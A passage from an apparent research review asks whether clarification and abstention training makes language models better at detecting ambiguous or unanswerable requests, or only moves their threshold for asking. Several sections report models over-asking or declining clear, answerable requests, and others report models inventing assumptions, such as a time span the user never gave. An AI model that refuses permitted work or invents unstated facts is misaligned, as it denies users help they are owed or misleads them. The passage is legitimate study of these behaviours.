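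Nahum and colleagues also found direct evidence that knowledge of the answers matters. They kept the clarified versions of each question fixed and changed only the model that answered them. On AmbigQA, the larger model in each family detected ambiguity better in all six comparisons, by up to 4.2 points of AUROC. A small model that knows only one of the rival answers may give it to every version, so the ambiguity goes undetected, and training on degraded prompts can't teach the model the answers it lacks.

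One detector appears to do much better. The system in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* generates ten candidate answers and uses a second model to judge which of them contradict each other. It was trained on factoid questions with corrected labels, and its published scores with Qwen2.5-14B imply a d′ of about 1.5. But about 79% of the questions from AmbER, a set of questions about entities that share a name, are ambiguous, compared with 25% of those from the other source, AmbigQA's source data. Labeling every AmbER question ambiguous and every other question unambiguous would give a d′ of about 1.4. The detector could have learned to do this, because it also receives a representation of the question itself.

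For a cleaner comparison, the same study prompted an untrained Qwen2.5-14B about ambiguity and tested it on the natural factoid questions and on trivia questions from which GPT-4o had removed details. The model's scores imply a d′ of about 0.4 on the factoid questions and 0.7 on the trivia questions. So natural ambiguity is harder to detect even for a model with no training that could have tied it to manufactured cues. The trained system caught visibly defective queries almost perfectly, but its F1 was only 62% to 66% on queries whose ambiguity depends on knowledge, even when it was given a relevant passage.

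Disputed labels also lower the scores. Suppose a third of the questions labeled ambiguous are really clear, as the stricter conflict definition implies, and the VagueBench models treat them like other clear questions. Gemma's hit rate on the truly ambiguous questions would then be about 41%, and its d′ would be about 0.6 instead of 0.43. Qwen's d′ would rise by a similar amount. Both would still be far below 3.0.

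Given these results, the low d′ on AmbigQA is poor evidence for cue-matching, because any method would have lost most of its sensitivity in moving from VagueBench to these questions. It is also no evidence for newly learned detection, since untrained models and simple prompts reach about the same level. The test does show that asking for clarification on 90% of the vague prompts in a benchmark does not predict how often a model will catch the ambiguity in ordinary questions.

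### Refusal that depends on an instruction

Even before these tests, researchers hoped that such training would teach something general. In 2023, Hanning Zhang and colleagues published R-Tuning, which identifies the training questions a model answers incorrectly and teaches it to say that it is unsure about them. The models also declined to answer some questions from datasets outside their training, and the researchers described refusal as a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. R-Tuning concerned gaps in the model's knowledge rather than in the user's request, but the idea influenced later work on both.

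Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, found support for this idea and an exception to it. They trained two small reasoning models on a mixture of trivia and math in which a quarter of the math problems were deliberately unanswerable. After training, Qwen3-4B declined 96.5% of the unanswerable questions in Self-Aware, a collection from other researchers, up from 53.9%. On synthetic unanswerable math from the same source as the training problems, the rate rose from 5.5% to 74.2%.

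Both tests used only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. The trained model didn't decline everything, since its accuracy on ordinary trivia rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. Its training in declining covered only short questions, but it also declined about 30% of the requests in FactScore, a test of long factual answers.

Wang and colleagues found an exception when they changed the prompt. They trained a model on data in which only half of the prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When they removed the instruction from every prompt at test time, accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero.

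Removing a sentence about how to reply doesn't make a question less defective, so this failure is hard to explain as a loss of detection. The model had probably learned to decline only when a prompt invited it to. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only responses that the model produces, and without the instruction it may have produced almost no refusals to reward. The result fits the looser version of the threshold account, in which training connects recognition to behavior, provided that the connection can depend on a phrase in the prompt.

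It also complicates every other transfer test. If a test changes both the questions and the instructions, a drop in asking might come from either. Here the behavior could vanish without any change to the unanswerable questions, so even a perfect match between training and test questions doesn't guarantee transfer to an assistant whose operator writes a different system prompt. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers include the instruction explicitly.

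### New subjects, same method of removal

Clarification training looks much better on AskBench, a set of tests built from existing exams (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026, *When and What to Ask*). In one part, AskMind, a language model removes or blurs critical details in a question and lists what it took out. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. A second model then plays the user and reveals a detail only if the tested model asks about it.

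Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on math and medical questions that the same procedure had degraded. They tested it on AskMind and on two collections from other groups. QuestBench-Math contains math problems that each lack one necessary fact, and IN3 contains both vague and clear instructions for software agents.

| Test | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AskMind | Correct final answers | 33.2% | 61.5% |
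| AskMind | Answers given only after recovering every missing detail | 21.4% | 67.9% |
| QuestBench-Math | Correct final answers | 32.0% | 53.9% |
| QuestBench-Math | Answers given only after recovering every missing detail | 37.9% | 83.5% |
| IN3, vague tasks | Asks at least once | 64.7% | 94.1% |
| IN3, clear tasks | Asks at least once | 0% | 37.5% |

AskMind covers some subjects that the training data did not, including graduate-level science, and the model improved on those too. But the same procedure produced the degraded questions for training and testing, and the same model acted as judge in both. Transfer between subjects matters because an agent will meet many of them, but it doesn't show that the model could find a gap that a person left by accident. AskMind also contains no questions that are clear from the start, so a model can't lose points for asking about one, although the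 researchers do count needless questions after the model has recovered all the missing information.

QuestBench-Math is stronger evidence because other researchers wrote it. The share of answered problems in which the model recovered the missing fact rose from under 40% to over 80%. A generic request for more information would not reliably recover that fact. Still, a math problem with one missing quantity closely resembles the degraded math problems used in training, so the two tests probably have more in common than both being about math.

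IN3 is the only one of the three that includes clear requests, and there the model began to over-ask. The published rates are all multiples of 1/17 for the vague tasks and 1/8 for the clear ones, which suggests that the test had only 17 vague and 8 clear tasks. If so, the model went from asking for clarification on 11 vague tasks and no clear ones to asking on 16 vague tasks and 3 clear ones. With the usual correction for zero counts, d′ moves from 1.9 to 1.7 and c from +0.6 to −0.6. This is almost exactly what the threshold account predicts, although a moderate change in d′ could easily go undetected with only 25 tasks.

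The reward explains much of this. During training, the model loses 2 points for answering before the last turn but only 0.8 for asking a question that addresses none of the missing details. Every such training question has something missing, so answering at once is never the right choice. This encourages a habit of asking first, and Zhao and colleagues themselves describe the result on IN3 as a bias toward asking before answering.

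They also trained a second model on questions that are complete but include a false claim stated with confidence. This model had no training on missing details, yet on AskMind it recovered all of them before 80.7% of its answers, more than the model trained on missing details. It also asked needless further questions in 14.1% of the dialogues, compared with 3.0% for the other model, and on IN3 it asked about every vague task and half of the clear ones. The model seems to have carried over mostly a general reluctance to answer at once. That reluctance can be useful, because a model that keeps asking recovers more details, but it is not a new ability to tell which requests have gaps.

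### Abstention and its rewards

Abstain-R1, the small model that did moderately well on questions about Minecraft, was trained with a method that directly penalizes false alarms. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on math problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. One unanswerable problem asks for x² + y without defining y. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the model gets 1 point for correctly answering an answerable problem and loses 1 for saying "I don't know." On an unanswerable problem, it gets 0.3 for saying so and another 0.7 if it correctly explains what is missing.

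This gives the model a reason to identify the gap before it declines. If it would answer half of the answerable problems correctly, it does better to decline once it is more than 60% sure that the problem is unanswerable, provided it can name the missing fact. Without naming the fact, it needs to be more than 83% sure.

Liang and colleagues report large improvements over the original model, and performance on unanswerable questions comparable to that of much larger systems such as DeepSeek-R1. Their main test uses the same groups of questions and the same pipeline as the fine-tuning examples, plus problems from the test portion of the math collection. It can show that the model learned the task, but not that the skill transfers. Self-Aware is a better test of transfer, but they report only how often the model declines the dataset's unanswerable questions.

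The best outside evidence remains the Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues, which differs from the training data in both its subject and how its gaps were made. Training raised Abstain-R1's d′ modestly there and added few false alarms, as we would expect if the model had become better at detecting ambiguity or at acting on what it detects. AskBench's model shows a different pattern on IN3, and a plausible reason is that only one of the two rewards heavily penalized needless caution.

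Rewards can also have the opposite effect. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on TimeQA, a set of questions about what was true at a given time, some of which have no answer. When asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, although the question had no correct answer. The researchers fine-tuned their models on worked reasoning from a stronger model and then used reinforcement learning.

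Reinforcement learning raised a model's detection rate for unanswerable questions by 20% over supervised fine-tuning alone. But supervised fine-tuning had made the models overconfident, and Zhou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning carried similar risks. One possible explanation is their reward, which gives 2 points for an exactly correct answer and 1 for a correct "No Answer". Under this reward, a model that is certain what the answer would be if one existed should abstain only when it is more than two-thirds sure that none does. These results are on TimeQA, where training and test questions share a source. They still show that examples of abstention in the training data don't by themselves make a model more cautious, since the balance of examples and rewards can make it less so.

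## Experiments that change one thing at a time

VagueBench and AmbigQA differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show why the trained models did so much worse on AmbigQA. A single-factor experiment avoids this problem. Researchers train two copies of a model with only one difference in the training, such as whether a training problem includes the sentence needed to solve it, then test both copies on the same questions. If only one copy improves, that difference must be the reason, apart from chance.

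Researchers can also shuffle the labels among the same training requests, so that each label stays as common as before but is unrelated to its request. If a model improves as much with shuffled labels as with true ones, it has learned only the format of the task or to give one answer more often.

### Practice with ambiguous tasks

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave models short sentences labeled X or Y and had them infer the rule. "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place, so its label could depend on either. More labeled sentences, up to 20 in total, gradually show which feature determines the label.

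The researchers fine-tuned davinci, an early OpenAI model without human-feedback training, on 272 of these prompts. They fine-tuned a control copy on prompts in which only one feature varied. For example, a prompt might mention both animals and people but only indoor places, so only one feature could explain its labels. They chose the fixed feature at random for each prompt, so the control copy's training data covered the same range of sentences overall.

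They then tested both copies on features that neither had trained on. The copy trained on ambiguous prompts caught up with text-davinci-002, a stronger model trained with human feedback, while the control copy did not improve. The improvement evidently came from practice in choosing between two readings, since practice with the format alone did not help.

However, neither copy could ask a question. The model learned to use further examples to choose an interpretation. This might make an assistant better at guessing what a user means, but it would not teach the assistant when a guess is too risky.

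### Ten updates on one problem

Li and Gu reduced the training data much further, to a single problem, the one about the payphone call. They updated Qwen3-4B only ten times. The problem's opening sentence is missing, so it refers to "that price" without giving it.

Their method, AbstentionOPSD, trains a model to imitate itself. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives a two-sentence prompt telling it to answer if the given information is enough and to abstain if it isn't. The student receives no such prompt. At each step, the student writes 32 responses to the payphone problem. For every token in them, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, given the same text so far. Training then reduces the following sum, averaged over the tokens of each response:

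Σ P(student) × ln [P(student) ÷ P(teacher)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities, and large when the student assigns high probability to tokens that the teacher rates as unlikely, such as the beginning of an invented price. Neither copy is told that the problem is unanswerable.

Li and Gu tested the trained model without any prompt on 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable questions. They also repeated the ten updates with other training problems. The d′ and c values below are calculated from their results, with the usual correction for zero counts.

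| Qwen3-4B trained on | Declines unanswerable | Declines answerable | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.0% | 0.0% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Nothing, but tested with the teacher's prompt | 74.8% | 0.6% | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Payphone problem, price missing | 86.1% | 3.2% | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Payphone problem, price restored | 45.8% | 0.0% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Solvable problem about picking apples | 60.9% | 0.3% | 2.9 | 1.2 |
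| Solvable problem about a polynomial | 50.0% | 0.0% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Puzzles with missing information but no math (average of five) | 76.7% | 5.4% | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Solvable puzzle without math | 49.8% | 0.0% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Request for an answer, with no question | 76.2% | 0.6% | 3.2 | 0.9 |

Ten training updates on the payphone problem lowered the threshold by more than one standard deviation and left d′ unchanged. The starting d′ is a rough estimate because, before training, the model never declined an answerable question. A single false abstention would have reduced the estimate to about 2.5. Even so, a large gain in d′ is unlikely. The 8-billion-parameter model in the same family behaved almost identically, with correct abstention rising from 47.8% to 85.9% and false abstention from 0.0% to 2.6%.

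### Why this favors the threshold account

One unanswerable problem can't teach a model to separate unanswerable problems from answerable ones. A model that declined everything would have satisfied the training just as well, and the teacher had no knowledge that the student lacked. Yet the trained model attempted about 97% of the answerable problems, so it must already have been able to tell the two kinds apart in most cases.

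The model's reasoning supports this. In one test problem, John goes to physical therapy for six weeks at $125 an hour, but the problem doesn't give the number or length of his sessions. The untrained model wrote that this information was missing, assumed one hour a week because the user probably expected a number, and answered $750. The trained model's reasoning included the same assumption and the same $750, but the model then declined to answer because the problem didn't support the assumption.

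To count such cases, Li and Gu had a judge model read the question and the reasoning, but not the final answer, and mark whether the reasoning mentioned a gap. Before training, the model identified a gap in 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions but still gave an unsupported answer to 135 of those 316, or 42.7%. After training, it identified a gap in 356 and gave an unsupported answer to 16 of them, or 4.5%.

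They also fitted a probe to the untrained model's activations to test whether it could separate solvable problems from unanswerable ones. Its AUROC averaged 0.957 across layers. When they applied the same probe to the trained model without refitting it, the average was 0.955. So the information the probe used was there before training and hardly changed, even though the model's answers changed a great deal.

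Training may also have improved detection somewhat, since the number of noted gaps rose from 316 to 356. If that number had stayed at 316 and only the override rate had fallen, the model would have acted on about 121 more gaps than before, compared with the actual increase of 159. Acting on noted gaps more often therefore explains at least three-quarters of the improvement, and the rest may come from noting more gaps.

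Part of that rise may reflect clearer writing rather than better detection. One physics question was "What is its oscillation frequency?", without naming the system. The untrained model wrote that the question didn't specify the system, but the judge marked its reasoning as failing to recognize that information was missing. The trained model wrote that the question was impossible to answer without knowing the system, and the judge gave it credit.

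### What the missing sentence contributes

Restoring the price removed the whole gain, so the improvement did not come from ten updates on payphone calls or from the teacher's prompt alone. However, besides supplying the missing fact, the restored sentence doubles the problem's length from 17 words to 34 and gives the phrase "that price" something to refer to.

A pair of puzzles without math controls for length better. One asks what decision an unspecified policy requires in an unnamed case. The other states a policy that gives urgent cases priority approval, then asks what an urgent case requires. They have 17 and 19 words, and both are about applying a policy. Training on the puzzle with no stated policy raised correct abstention to 74.0%, while training on the solvable one left it at 49.8%. Length can't explain this difference, though words like "unspecified" and "missing" make it obvious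 that the first puzzle lacks information.

The puzzle results are also evidence against a simple form of cue-matching, in which the model only memorizes the wording it was trained on. The puzzles contain no numbers or mathematical terms, so they share little wording with the math problems in the test. Training on them still made the model decline math problems with missing facts.

Li and Gu argue that the training works because the problem is missing information, but training on the apples problem, which is fully solvable, also raised correct abstention by 14 percentage points, more than a third of the gain from the payphone problem. The same training cut the average length of responses to unanswerable questions from about 4,500 tokens to 1,500. Shorter responses give the model fewer opportunities to invent an assumption, so some of the gain may come from a general change in how it reasons.

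Other work also suggests that such training affects more than abstention. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with missing premises shortened responses to hard but answerable math problems in two model families, and slightly improved the results.

Two other training problems were labeled "unanswerable" but have answers. One describes a triangle whose two larger angles are two and three times the smallest, so the largest is 90 degrees. The other asks for the smallest number of coins that, added to 53, gives a total above 200 that divides equally among eight bags. The total is 208, so the answer is 155. Training on these problems barely changed abstention. Li and Gu suggest that the puzzles were so intricate that even the teacher hesitated to call them unanswerable. But the two runs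 were in effect further controls with nothing missing, and like most of the other solvable problems, they failed to increase abstention. That supports Li and Gu better than their own explanation does.

### Limits of the payphone result

These mislabeled problems also show a weakness of the test, since nearly half of its unanswerable questions come from the same collection as the training problems. That collection was produced by automatic editing, which often leaves visible damage. In one training problem, a story about Mary baking a cake ends by asking how many emails Jack received. The physics question about "its" frequency comes from another collection but is damaged in a similar way.

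The model may therefore have detected broken text rather than missing information. Training would then have lowered its threshold for asking about broken text and left d′ unchanged, as the threshold account predicts. But the model might still fail to detect the missing budget in "Recommend a laptop", because the sentence is complete and natural. The experiment shows that the model could already separate these test questions, but not which features it used.

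The same doubt applies to the training request with no question in it, "Please provide a clear and concise answer to a general question." It contains no problem that could be missing a premise, yet training on it raised correct abstention to 76.2% with almost no false alarms. Li and Gu reasonably call this a missing referent. A broader explanation is that any request will work if the prompted model declines it and the unprompted model doesn't. That fits a change of threshold very well, but it means we can learn little about what the model detects from the content of the training problem.

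This experiment used only small Qwen3 models, and Qwen models have responded unusually to training before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its score on a math test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) also found gains from random rewards in Qwen when the training prompts covered a narrow range, but the same approach made an OLMo model's score on grade-school math collapse. Training on one problem is about as narrow as possible, so testing a second model family would have been valuable.

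The gap between recognizing a problem with a question and declining to answer it is probably more widespread. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) found that models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters represented impossible math and code questions differently from possible ones, but often answered the impossible ones anyway.

Li and Gu's low rate of false alarms may depend on stopping training early. In their comparison, a model trained on 672 unanswerable problems and no answerable ones had a false abstention rate of only 1.2%, but it was trained on each problem only once. They warn that longer training on a single problem gradually makes the model decline hard science questions that it should attempt. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) trains on equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems because incomplete problems alone would bias a model toward treating every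 problem as incomplete.

### The same knowledge with the opposite answer

Dong and colleagues designed a test, FLIPACT, in which wording is a poor guide to the answer. Each question describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. The questions come in sets of four, which pair each of two tools with each of two situations.

| State of the room | Humidifier (adds 2 steps of moisture) | Industrial dehumidifier (removes 3) |
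|---|---|---|
| Very dry (−2) | Yes, score +2 | No, score −3 |
| Dangerously wet (+3) | No, score −2 | Yes, score +3 |

If v is the room's distance from normal and m is the tool's effect, the score is

ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

The score measures how much closer to normal the tool brings the room, and the correct answer is "Yes" when it is above zero. All four questions require the same knowledge of what each tool does and what each room needs. Only the combination of tool and room determines the answer.

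A classifier that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights can't get all four questions right. Together, the two "Yes" questions contain exactly the same words as the two "No" questions, so the two pairs have equal total scores, and no choice of weights can put both "Yes" questions above a cutoff and both "No" questions below it. As expected, a classifier given only the wording reached an AUROC of 0.498, where chance is 0.5, on situations and tools it hadn't trained on. Some of the 1,880 questions in the full set don't belong to complete groups of four, but every situation has equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers.

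Dong and colleagues fit a curve to each model's answers:

P(Yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity, because a model that distinguishes helpful actions from harmful ones has a steeper curve. The threshold τ is the score at which the model says "Yes" half the time. It corresponds to c, and a positive value means the model is reluctant to act. When models answered without step-by-step reasoning, the researchers could estimate the threshold well for 21 of them, and 18 of those were reluctant.

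### Moving the threshold without labels

To move the threshold, Dong and colleagues steered a model toward "Yes" by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They then trained an unsteered copy to reproduce the steered model's answers on half the questions. As in AbstentionOPSD, the teacher was a version of the student, and the training did not use the correct answers.

In a separate experiment, they trained the same four models on the correct answers. The table gives results on the other half of the questions, which shared no tools or situations with the training half. Each cell lists the value before training, after training to imitate the steered copy, and after training on the correct answers.

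| Model | Sensitivity a | Threshold τ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, 0.55, 1.09 | +2.33, −2.11, −0.02 | 60%, 64%, 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, 0.73, 1.22 | +1.88, +0.86, +0.18 | 65%, 70%, 83% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36, 0.35, 1.56 | +2.17, +0.30, −0.41 | 59%, 61%, 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59, 0.42, 1.16 | +3.47, +0.19, +0.08 | 59%, 62%, 79% |

Imitating the steered copy moved every threshold toward acting and did not significantly change sensitivity. When the teacher instead used a random vector of the same size, the threshold moved at most a fifth as far. The estimates for Qwen3-8B and Mistral are too imprecise to exclude a real change in sensitivity. But on five outside benchmarks, the AUROC of each model's answer probabilities stayed within 0.02 of its original value, while the threshold moved toward acting.

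A fair part of the shift reflected a preference for the word "Yes". When the researchers asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" rather than "Yes" meant acting, most of the shift reversed direction. For Qwen3-8B, imitation raised the rate of acting by 30 percentage points under the original wording but lowered it by 11 points under the reversed wordings.

The preference for "Yes" doesn't fully explain the shift toward acting, at least for two of the models. Dong and colleagues made another teacher by raising the probability of "Yes", and trained copies of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B to imitate it. On two tests without yes-or-no answers, these copies shifted less toward acting than those that had imitated the steered model. But for Qwen3-8B, the preference for "Yes" still produced half to three-quarters of the shift. Similarly, training a model to ask for clarification might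 change both its habit of beginning replies with a question and its threshold for asking, and counting its questions would not separate the two changes.

### What labels add

Training on the correct answers raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points and made every model's curve much steeper. As a control, Dong and colleagues shuffled the labels only among matched questions, which kept the prompts and the share of "Yes" answers the same. Training on the shuffled labels lowered accuracy by about 4 to 7 points, so the improvement must come from the link between situations and answers.

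It also can't come from counting words, since the word-based classifier failed. This is much better evidence that labels can teach a model a real distinction than VagueBench provides, because in VagueBench a vague verb almost always accompanies the label "ask". The models also applied the distinction to tools and situations that weren't in their training data.

Some of the improvement may come from learning the test's conventions. FLIPACT counts a tool as unwise when it overshoots and leaves the situation no better. A typical untrained model accepted such tools 40% of the time, nearly as often as it accepted helpful ones. Questions about such tools make up 12.5% of the set, so learning this convention alone could raise a typical model's accuracy by up to 5 points.

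Labels may also have taught the models to use knowledge they already had, since all four probably knew what a humidifier does before training. The gain in sensitivity is therefore consistent with both a new ability to detect ambiguity and the looser threshold account.

The effects of training did not carry over reliably to outside benchmarks about when to use a tool or whether a problem has enough information. Sensitivity rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled labels produced changes just as large.

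The VagueBench models also did far better on their own kind of data than on other data. Word cues could not have produced the FLIPACT models' improvement, so a model can evidently learn a real distinction that is too narrow to help with other tasks. The VagueBench models may have learned such a distinction too.

### From acting to asking

FLIPACT is limited as evidence about clarification because its questions contain every fact a model needs. The model has to combine those facts correctly, whereas an assistant given an underspecified request has to notice that a fact is missing. Sensitivity to the facts in a question might have little to do with sensitivity to missing ones.

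The threshold results generalize better to the outside benchmarks, because one of them, QuestBench, directly tests whether a model recognizes missing information. The model sees a complete math problem and a version with a fact removed, and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it has enough information to solve each. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave the complete version a higher score for "Yes" in 92% of all pairs, even though it answered "No" to both versions in 187 of 288 pairs.

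After Qwen3-8B learned to imitate its steered copy on questions about humidifiers and other tools, it classified both the complete and incomplete versions correctly in 117 of those 187 pairs. In another 59, it called both versions complete. The complete version still scored higher in 93% to 94% of all pairs, so most of the visible change came from a lower threshold for calling a problem complete, even though the training contained no incomplete problems.

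The same kind of shift can make an assistant stop asking questions it should ask. In one example from When2Call, a test of tool use, a user requested temperature readings from a sensor network without giving a time span. Qwen3-8B correctly did not call the tool at first. When Dong and colleagues steered the model toward acting, it called the tool with a time span the user had not given.

A model's threshold also depends on whether it can ask. Dong and colleagues tested JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on When2Call. When JEV only judged whether to use a tool, its c was −1.15, a strong lean toward acting. When it could use the tool, ask or decline, it chose to ask in most of the cases that called for a question, and c rose to +0.02. A threshold measured with yes-or-no questions therefore can't be applied directly to an assistant that is free to ask.

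FLIPACT's design could be applied to clarification, though. Take two requests about company accounts and two tables that might accompany them:

| Request | Table of net sales for several years | Table of several categories for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| "What was the 2019 figure?" | Answer | Ask which category |
| "What was the net sales figure?" | Ask which year | Answer |

Each request is clear with one table and unclear with the other. A model has to compare what the user specified with what the table leaves open, because it can't tell whether the request is clear from its length or verb, or from the table alone. This is much closer to detecting missing information than reacting to "Work on this article" is.

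### How the two experiments fit together

AbstentionOPSD and FLIPACT support different accounts partly because their training signals came from different places.

| Result | Account it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ten updates on the payphone problem increase abstention, with d′ about the same | Threshold | Whether the model already recognized missing facts or only damaged wording |
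| Restoring the price removes the gain | Threshold, since the ten updates alone did not make the model more cautious | How much comes from the missing fact and how much from the broken reference |
| The probe's accuracy stays the same while overrides fall | Threshold | Some new detection, because the model also noted more gaps |
| Imitating a steered copy moves FLIPACT's threshold, with little change in sensitivity | None directly, but it shows that training can move the threshold alone | What ordinary clarification labels teach |
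| Correct labels raise sensitivity on FLIPACT | Detection, or the looser threshold account | Why the gain fails to carry over to other tasks |

When a model imitates a prompted or steered copy of itself, the teacher has no information that the student lacks, so training naturally changes the threshold. Correct labels add outside information and can raise sensitivity. Ordinary clarification fine-tuning uses labels and example questions from outside the model, so it resembles FLIPACT's label training more than AbstentionOPSD. Li and Gu's result shows that a model can abstain far more often without learning to detect anything new, but a model trained on thousands of labeled requests may still have learned to detect something new. Unlike FLIPACT, most clarification datasets leave surface cues in place, so the model could be detecting either gaps in the requests or those cues.

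## Measurements inside the model

Counting a model's clarifying questions can't show whether it detected ambiguity before replying. Researchers have tested for this by asking models directly whether a request is unclear and by examining their internal activations. Both methods find signs of ambiguity detection in models that rarely ask for clarification, as the threshold account predicts. But many of these measurements compare unclear questions with longer rewrites that add details, so they may partly reflect differences in length.

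### Judging a question and answering it

*Knowing but Not Showing* tested ten models on the same 1,000 AmbigQA questions. Each model had to answer every question and, in a separate prompt that defined ambiguity, judge whether it was ambiguous. The table gives results for six of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, with d′ calculated from their judgments.

| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | d′ of verdicts | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions |
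|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.65 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.55 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.53 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 0.63 | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 0.19 | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 0.04 | 1.9% | 2.8% |

GPT-4.1 judged about three-quarters of the 575 ambiguous questions to be ambiguous, but asked for clarification on only 2 of them when it had to answer. Some of that gap exists because the researchers had asked for an answer.

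The verdicts are also weaker evidence that models recognize ambiguity than the paper's title implies. GPT-4.1 called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so it would often ask for clarification needlessly if it asked whenever it reached that verdict. GPT-4 distinguished ambiguous from clear questions nearly as well, but had a much stricter threshold for calling a question ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B called about 70% of all questions ambiguous, so its verdicts are hardly evidence that it recognizes ambiguity without showing it.

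Adding Wikipedia passages to the questions made GPT-4o call fewer of them ambiguous, whether or not they were. Its c rose from −0.58 to +0.02, while its d′ rose only from 0.55 to 0.68. The researchers suspect that models rely on "superficial signals", such as the presence of a passage that seems to answer the question. A model's judgment of whether a question is ambiguous can therefore depend on a superficial cue, just as its decision to ask a clarifying question can.

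### Math problems with a piece missing

The evidence of recognition is better in math. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 split math problems into a goal, premises and background, remove one piece, and reassemble the rest. One original problem gives a bicycle's speed as 20 feet per minute and asks for it in inches per second. The missing-premise version omits the speed. The missing-goal version is just "A bicycle is traveling at 20 feet per minute."

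Five reasoning models received these problems, first with no instruction and then with an instruction to ask for information if they needed it. The table shows how often each model asked without and with that instruction, on problems from the MATH 500 collection.

| Model | Missing premise | Missing goal | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.1% → 48.7% | 4.3% → 48.7% | 0.4% → 1.2% |
| Qwen3 Plus | 21.6% → 51.6% | 35.5% → 58.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
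| o3-mini | 27.4% → 50.7% | 19.2% → 35.0% | 0.0% → 0.4% |
| Grok 3 mini | 34.2% → 55.7% | 15.8% → 48.7% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 33.7% → 53.4% | 12.0% → 44.9% | 0.4% → 2.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever asked what to solve for, even when the problem contained no question. It could probably detect that the question was missing, and adding one instruction made it ask eleven times as often.

On VagueBench, a similar instruction made Qwen ask about complete requests nearly as often as vague ones. Here the extra questions went almost entirely to incomplete problems, so these models could already tell many incomplete problems from complete ones but were reluctant to ask. On Omni-MATH, a harder collection, the models with the instruction asked questions on 4% to 8% of complete problems, so they separated the two kinds less cleanly.

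Even with the instruction, the models failed to ask about roughly half of the incomplete problems. The length of their reasoning suggests that some of the missing premises affected them anyway. Without the instruction, when DeepSeek-R1 did not ask about a MATH 500 problem with a missing premise, it wrote about twice as much reasoning as on complete problems. But a model may also write more because a problem is hard, so the extra length is only a hint that it noticed the missing premise.

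### How a probe works

Asking a model for a verdict changes its task, whereas a probe can test the model while it reads an ordinary question. As the model reads, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model, uses 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers train a linear probe on them in four steps:

1. They collect questions with known labels, 1 for ambiguous and 0 for clear.
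2. They run the model on each question and record the activations at one layer, either for the last token or averaged over all tokens. Call the resulting list h.
3. They give each number in h a weight, add up the weighted numbers, and turn the sum into a probability: P(ambiguous) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))). They adjust the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The model itself doesn't change.
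4. They test the probe on questions that it did not train on.

If a probe predicts the ambiguity labels accurately, the activations contain information that correlates with the labels. That information may reflect something other than ambiguity, and the model may not use it. For example, a probe might recover a prompt's word count from the activations even if the model doesn't use word count to choose its reply. To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it in the activations and see whether the replies change.

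### One to three neurons

Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the VagueBench researchers, did both in their study of neurons. A neuron here is one position in the list of activations. They trained probes on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions, using activations averaged over the prompt at layer 14, and tested them on 1,000 of each.

To find the positions that the probe relied on most, they then ranked the positions by the size of their weights, added random noise to the top few, and measured how much the probe's accuracy fell. One position mattered most in Mistral 7B, one in Gemma 7B and three in Llama 3.1 8B. They retrained the probes on those positions alone.

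| Model | Neurons | AmbigQA, all positions | AmbigQA, neurons only | SituatedQA, all positions | SituatedQA, neurons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 93.3% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 90.7% | 88.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% |
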